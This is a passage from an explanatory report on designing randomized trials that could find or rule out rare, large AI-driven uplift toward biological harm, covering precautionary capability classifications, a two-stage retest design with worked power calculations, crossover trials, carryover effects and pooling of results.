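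OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, a model that can browse the web and carry out tasks. It classified the model as having "High" biological capability, defined as being able to meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI wrote in the system card that it had no definitive evidence of this and chose the classification as a precaution. Boaz Barak, a researcher at the company, said that releasing the model without comprehensive safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible" (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI gave GPT-5 the same classification for the same reason. In *Risky Business*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological risks, praised the approach as an example for other developers.

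OpenAI's main reason was that each new model had been only slightly more capable than the last, but the small steps added up. The argument is statistically sound. Suppose each of five new models raises scores by 0.3 standard deviations. A trial with 25 people per arm that compares one model with its predecessor has only about an 18% chance of detecting the improvement. The five steps total 1.5 standard deviations, which a trial of the same size would almost certainly detect if it compared the newest model with the internet alone. The argument therefore supports both caution and keeping an internet-only arm in every trial.

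OpenAI also asked seven experts to spend three to five hours each with a version of ChatGPT agent that didn't refuse dangerous requests. They thought it could greatly help people with laboratory experience, and that among novices the real threat was someone resourceful and persistent. They also found that it made errors that could set a moderately experienced user back by months. This is close to a claim of tail uplift, but it is expert opinion about what other people might do, with no control arm. The companies adopted precautionary classifications when they didn't know whether the effect existed, so those classifications aren't further evidence that it does.

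METR recommends that companies build safeguards before any trial shows an urgent need for them. Filters take months to develop, and using them early gives developers time to make them block fewer harmless questions. METR is more relaxed about waiting for trial results when a company can still tighten a model's safeguards after release and misuse in the meantime is unlikely. It makes an exception for irreversible releases, because a developer can't add safeguards to copies of a model that people have already downloaded.

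## Designing a trial that could find or exclude tail uplift

Companies can add safeguards before they know whether tail uplift is real, but they need better evidence to decide whether to keep the safeguards. A two-stage trial could provide it. In the first stage, a few hundred people attempt a task with or without AI. In the second, the best performers from both arms attempt new tasks, some with AI and some without.

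### Registering the tail outcome first

Before anyone takes part, the researchers publicly register what would count as tail uplift: the outcome, the threshold, the share of people they expect to gain and the statistical test. They also register which result would count against the claim. Registering everything at the start is safer than registering the full analysis plan once the trial is under way, as Hong and colleagues did for the Active Site trial.

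The threshold should reflect a decision that someone might make. The forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues associated a fivefold uplift with roughly a doubling of outbreak risk. A company that would tighten its safeguards if the risk doubled could therefore design its trial to detect a fivefold gain. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run or were running trials of AI assistance. One suggested that, before a trial, researchers survey decision-makers and experts about how well its tasks represent the real risk, and record what people expect the results to imply.

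*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends that researchers who want to compare subgroups, such as experienced and inexperienced AI users, name the subgroups at this point and calculate the power to detect a difference between them.

### Choosing harmless tasks of middling difficulty

A trial needs more participants when its tasks are nearly impossible or very easy. Suppose AI doubles the odds of success. If half of people succeed without AI, a trial needs about 130 people per arm for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. It needs about 400 per arm if only 6.6% succeed without AI, as in Active Site's core sequence, and about 490 if 90% do. Active Site reports that it could detect differences more easily on individual tasks and steps, where success rates were closer to 50%.

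A single task that half the participants pass can't identify the best 10%. Researchers can instead add up the results of several such tasks, or several steps of one task, to get a score on which few people come near the maximum. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the risks and possible safeguards, recommends measuring five abilities separately: finding information, planning experiments, troubleshooting, carrying out the work and recovering from failure. Separate scores would also show which abilities improved in a standout participant.

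Researchers need more than a small pilot to find out how hard the tasks are. If four of 20 people succeed in a pilot, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 6% to 44%. Hong and colleagues overestimated how many of their participants would finish, and they suggest larger pilots. A practitioner interviewed by Paskov and colleagues proposed trying tasks on AI agents first. This could reveal badly designed tasks cheaply, but it wouldn't show how many people would succeed.

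The tasks can be harmless and still require relevant skills. Active Site's participants made a virus that can't reproduce by itself and is generally simpler to build than influenza. But a gain on a harmless task may be larger or smaller than the gain on a dangerous one. Another practitioner warned that finding no uplift on one route to a weapon doesn't rule out uplift on routes the study left out.

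### Recruiting people who might be in the tail

If the people who gain most are already very good at using AI, a trial of ordinary novices will include few of them. A practitioner at an AI company told Paskov and colleagues that complete novices might show little uplift at first but succeed after six months of learning to use AI.

Recruiting skilled users can make a trial much smaller. Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, and AI adds 20 points to a responder's score and nothing to anyone else's. If 5% of participants are responders, the average gain is one point, and the trial needs about 1,700 people per arm for an 80% chance of detecting it. If 20% are responders, the average gain is four points, and about 130 people per arm are enough.

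If a trial recruits only skilled users, its results don't describe people in general. Suppose skilled users make up 5% of adults and a fifth of them are responders. Those responders are only 1% of all adults, and the trial would provide no data on the other 95%, who are not skilled users. The researchers therefore have to define a skilled user in advance, preferably by a practical test, and estimate separately how common such people are. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* recommends reporting uplift separately for each level of expertise instead of extrapolating from one group to another.

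Strict entry criteria also make recruitment harder. Gupta and colleagues invited over 7,000 people to Amazon's trial, and more than 2,000 registered, but only 527 ended up in the study. They excluded people with no relevant education and people with a lot of it.

No trial can recruit the malicious actors it is meant to study, so researchers have to use volunteers with different motives. *STREAM (ChemBio)* notes that incentives may dramatically affect participants' performance. A large bonus for success could bring volunteers' determination closer to a real attacker's, but it would also give those in the control arm a reason to use AI secretly.

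### Testing experts against themselves

Active Site thinks its method could be extended to PhD students. One argument for testing experts is that they need less help, so AI might enable them to finish a dangerous project well before it could enable novices to. Trials of novices could then give the warning too late. But there are far more novices than experts, and even a small gain among novices could matter.

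Someone who has just finished a PhD and someone with 20 years in virology may both qualify as experts, and in a small trial chance could easily put more of the veterans in one arm. A crossover trial avoids this imbalance because each expert works both with and without AI, on different tasks of similar difficulty.

A crossover trial can need far fewer experts than a trial that splits them between two arms. If lasting skill accounts for 60% of the variance in scores, a crossover with 20 experts measures the average gain as precisely as a two-arm trial with 100. If it accounts for 80%, 10 experts are enough. These figures assume that AI helps every expert equally and that nothing learned under one condition affects scores under the other.

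A crossover's efficiency doesn't help researchers find rare responders. If 5% of experts are responders, a group of 20 will include none about 36% of the time, however precisely the researchers measure each person. A small crossover can therefore test well whether experts gain on average, but it can easily miss the few who gain a great deal.

### When learning carries over

The order of the conditions matters because people learn as they go. In Amazon's trial, one group planned without AI on the first day and revised its plans with AI on the second. No group had a second day without AI, so any improvement could have come from the AI or from the extra day of work.

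Randomizing the order of the conditions solves only part of this problem. For example, AI might add 10 points, practice might add 3 points to whichever task comes second, and people who start with AI might remember enough to score 4 points higher on the later task without it.

| Order | Score with AI | Score without AI | Apparent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI first | 63 | 50 | 13 |
| With AI first | 60 | 57 | 3 |
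| Average | 61.5 | 53.5 | 8 |

Averaging the two orders cancels the effect of practice, but the estimated gain is still 8 points instead of 10, because people who used AI first still had some of what they learned from it when they worked without it. The researchers can measure this carryover by adding a group that works without AI both times. That group would score 53 on its second task, compared with 57 for people who had just used AI, so the carryover is 4 points. The researchers can also reduce it by choosing tasks that draw on different knowledge.

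Skilled AI users may also refuse to work without AI. *Cyborg evals*, an essay on testing people who work with AI, quotes a February 2026 update from METR on an uplift study of software developers. Between 30% and 50% of the developers surveyed said they were withholding some tasks from the study because they did not want to do them without AI. If AI helped most on these tasks, the study would underestimate uplift.

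The essay proposes comparing people who use current AI with people who use the next generation. This trial would be easier to run, but it would measure only the latest improvement. To measure how much AI has added in total, researchers still need some people to work without it. They can reduce refusals by assigning the tasks and paying participants equally well whether or not they use AI.

### Keeping the conditions separate and the AI fixed

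People in the control group of an AI trial can open a chatbot at home, whereas those in a drug trial's control group usually can't get the drug. Active Site blocked AI tools on its devices and network, and the two arms worked in separate spaces. Four of the 76 people in the control arm still said later that they had occasionally used AI to help with the study, but excluding them didn't change the conclusions.

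Control participants who break the rules and use AI could distort a search for tail uplift more than an estimate of average uplift. If the people most skilled with AI are also the most tempted to use it, some of the control arm's best scores may be AI-assisted. Practitioners suggested monitoring AI use, lending participants restricted laptops, and letting them admit at the end, without losing their pay, that they had broken the rules.

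Researchers also need to keep the AI the same throughout a trial. A practitioner running a cybersecurity study noticed that a model had begun to refuse more requests after an unannounced update. In Active Site's trial, participants gained access to GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, and to Claude Opus 4.1 on August 18, four days before the trial ended. The trial therefore measured the effect of access to a changing set of models.

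If the model changes between the stages of a two-stage trial, participants who stood out in the first stage could look better or worse in the second because of the change. The developer would have to guarantee access to one version throughout, and that version may be out of date by the time the researchers publish.

### A worked example with 150 people per arm

Suppose researchers randomly assign 300 people to two arms of 150 and then retest the top 15 people (10%) in each arm. Each of these 30 people attempts eight new tasks, four with AI and four without, in random order. New graders mark the work without knowing anyone's first score or original arm, or which answers were written with AI. As in Amazon's trial, at least two experts grade each answer, and another also grades it if their scores are far apart.

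The numbers depend on these assumptions:

- Scores without AI follow a bell curve with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10.
- Under "luck only", all the variation in scores is luck. AI has no effect.
- Under "lasting skill only", 60% of the variance comes from skill and 40% from luck. AI has no effect.
- Under "real response to AI", skill and luck are the same as under "lasting skill only", but AI adds 20 points to the scores of 5% of people on every task. It does nothing for the rest, and responders are no more or less skilled than other people.
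- All 30 standouts return, the new tasks are as hard and as reliable as the first, and no learning carries over.

The best 15 of 150 people average about 17.4 points above the mean. At the retest, they lose all of that lead under "luck only" and keep 60% of it under "lasting skill only". The last column gives the number of people who average more than 10 points higher on the four AI tasks than on the four tasks without AI.

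| Explanation | Standouts' original arm | First score | Retest with AI | Retest without AI | Gained over 10 points, out of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luck only | Either | 67.4 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 1.2 |
| Lasting skill only | Either | 67.4 | 60.4 | 60.4 | 0.2 |
| Real response to AI | AI plus internet | 71.1 | 65.4 | 58.5 | 5.2 |
| Real response to AI | Internet only | 67.4 | 61.4 | 60.4 | 0.9 |

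If the response is real, about five of the 15 standouts from the AI arm are responders. Without AI, this group does slightly worse than the standouts from the control arm, because some of its members reached the top through AI rather than skill. The control arm's standouts include fewer than one responder on average, because being a responder gave no advantage in that arm.

The researchers could register the following rule for the 15 standouts from the AI arm:

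1. If four or more gain over 10 points, the trial supports tail uplift.
2. If none or one does, it counts against the claim that 5% of people gain 20 points.
3. If two or three do, the trial is inconclusive.

If the claim is true, the trial will support it about 80% of the time and count against it less than 2% of the time. The trial will wrongly support the claim about 3% of the time if all the variation is luck, and almost never if the variation comes from skill and luck in the assumed proportions.

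The first stage alone would be much weaker. Under the same assumptions, about 10 people in the control arm and 15 in the AI arm would score above 65, and the trial would have about a one in six chance of detecting this difference. A trial without a retest would need around 1,200 people per arm to detect it 80% of the time. The retest greatly increases the chance of detection because it repeatedly compares each person with themselves and concentrates on the group where responders are most common.

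It is important that each participant does four tasks per condition, because with only one, about 13% of people whom AI doesn't help would appear to gain more than 10 points, even if skill accounted for 60% of the variance. With four tasks, only about 1% would.

A modest gain shared by everyone could also trigger the rule. If AI added 5 points to everyone's score, about two standouts in each group would gain over 10 points, and the AI arm's group would include at least four such people about one time in eight. But the first stage would almost certainly detect such a general gain, and the control arm's standouts would show it too, so the researchers could distinguish it from tail uplift.

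The trial is much less useful for smaller or rarer effects. If responders gain 10 points instead of 20, the chance of meeting the rule falls from about 80% to 6%. If they gain 20 points but make up only 1% of people, it falls to about 4%. The trial could exclude the original claim but not these weaker ones.

The AI arm would contain seven or eight responders on average, but only about five of them would be in the retest. The others would have been too unskilled or unlucky to reach the top 10%. To estimate how many responders the first stage missed, the researchers would also have to retest a random sample of the remaining participants.

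Eight retests are feasible for written or computer-based tasks that take a few hours, but not for an eight-week laboratory project. Laboratory researchers would have to divide the work into short modules and retest people on those. Romero-Severson and colleagues already recommend measuring success at key points in a modular task, because they prefer detailed records to a single yes-or-no answer. Researchers could collect such records in a two-stage trial too, and the most useful would be those of people whose gains persisted on a retest.

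### Publishing every comparison

The researchers should report every outcome, threshold and subgroup they compared, and the retest results of every standout. They should also report how many standouts declined to return. If those who suspected they had been lucky stayed away, the ones who came back would look more consistent than the standouts as a whole.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends sharing data and code so that others can check the analysis. It cites a large project in the social and behavioral sciences in which independent analysts reanalyzed published data. They reached the same general conclusion 74% of the time but closely matched the original estimate only 34% of the time. A tail result that depends on a handful of people would be especially sensitive to analysts' choices.

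Developers' commercial interests and the danger of spreading harmful information limit what researchers can publish. Paskov and colleagues discussed 16 studies with their interviewees, who didn't expect to publish three of them for proprietary or security reasons. One proposed solution is tiered access, in which vetted reviewers see more than the public does. Much of the evidence needed for a tail claim consists of scores, trial arms and dates, which researchers can release without the plans that participants wrote, and more easily still if the tasks are harmless.

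### What such a trial would cost

Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant. At that rate, a trial with 300 people would cost about $3.7 million before any retests. That estimate is probably too high, because METR reports that most of the costs are fixed, and written tasks need no laboratory. METR also considers the cost of Active Site's trial comparable to that of leading biology benchmarks, the standard question sets developers use to test their models. Two of these cost an estimated $0.4 million and $2.9 million.

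METR sees a shortage of skilled staff, especially people who can run operations, as a bigger obstacle than money. The Active Site trial took a team of four more than a year of dedicated work, which included designing and testing the tasks, getting ethical approval and recruiting 153 people. METR counted four launches of leading AI models during the trial itself. Companies typically have only days or weeks between finishing a model and its planned release.

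The practitioners' experience suggests that a trial with 300 people would be unusually large. The 16 studies they discussed had a median of 110 participants, with a range from fewer than 20 to nearly 5,000. If a trial of the median size is split into two equal arms, the top 10% of each arm is five or six people, too few for the rule in the worked example. The interviews took place in mid-2025, and only one of the 16 practitioners worked at an AI company, so companies' own trials may differ.

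### Combining trials and repeating them

Several teams could reach a larger sample by pooling their results. Six trials with 150 people per arm would provide 900 per arm, enough to detect an increase in a rare success rate from 1% to 3%. But the trials would need to use the same tasks, thresholds and kind of control arm. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* warns against directly comparing uplift estimates from written tests, computer-based tasks and laboratory work, and averaging them would have the same problem.

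Even with matching tasks, researchers have to compare the arms within each trial before combining the results. Suppose AI has no effect in either of two trials. In the first, 30 of 100 people succeed with AI and 15 of 50 without it. The second trial recruited weaker participants, and 5 of 50 succeed with AI and 10 of 100 without it. Adding up the numbers gives a success rate of 23% with AI and 17% without. The difference appears only because most of the stronger participants had AI and most of the weaker ones didn't.

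METR proposes running in-depth trials about twice a year, alongside quicker tests of each new model. AI companies could fund the trials jointly, or government institutes could run them. METR also suggests that a single trial could continue indefinitely, recruiting new participants as new models came out, if constant evidence were necessary. Active Site plans to repeat its own trial, and Rodriguez and colleagues expect that newer models could produce more uplift.

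That expectation is a good reason to repeat the trial, but it makes pooling trials from different years harder to justify. At two trials a year, collecting six would take about three years, and the average would mix the effects of AI systems with very different abilities. Later participants would also be better at using AI. Running the same protocol at several sites at once, with the same version of the AI, would avoid both problems.

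Trials repeated every six months are better suited to tracking change. To make the results comparable, researchers would have to include an internet-only arm in every trial and reuse some tasks, keeping them secret so that neither participants nor AI models could learn the answers in advance. They would also have to allow for the number of trials, because ten trials over five years, each with the usual 5% cut-off, would have a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. They could therefore treat an isolated alarm as a reason to retest the participants who stood out and run the next trial early.
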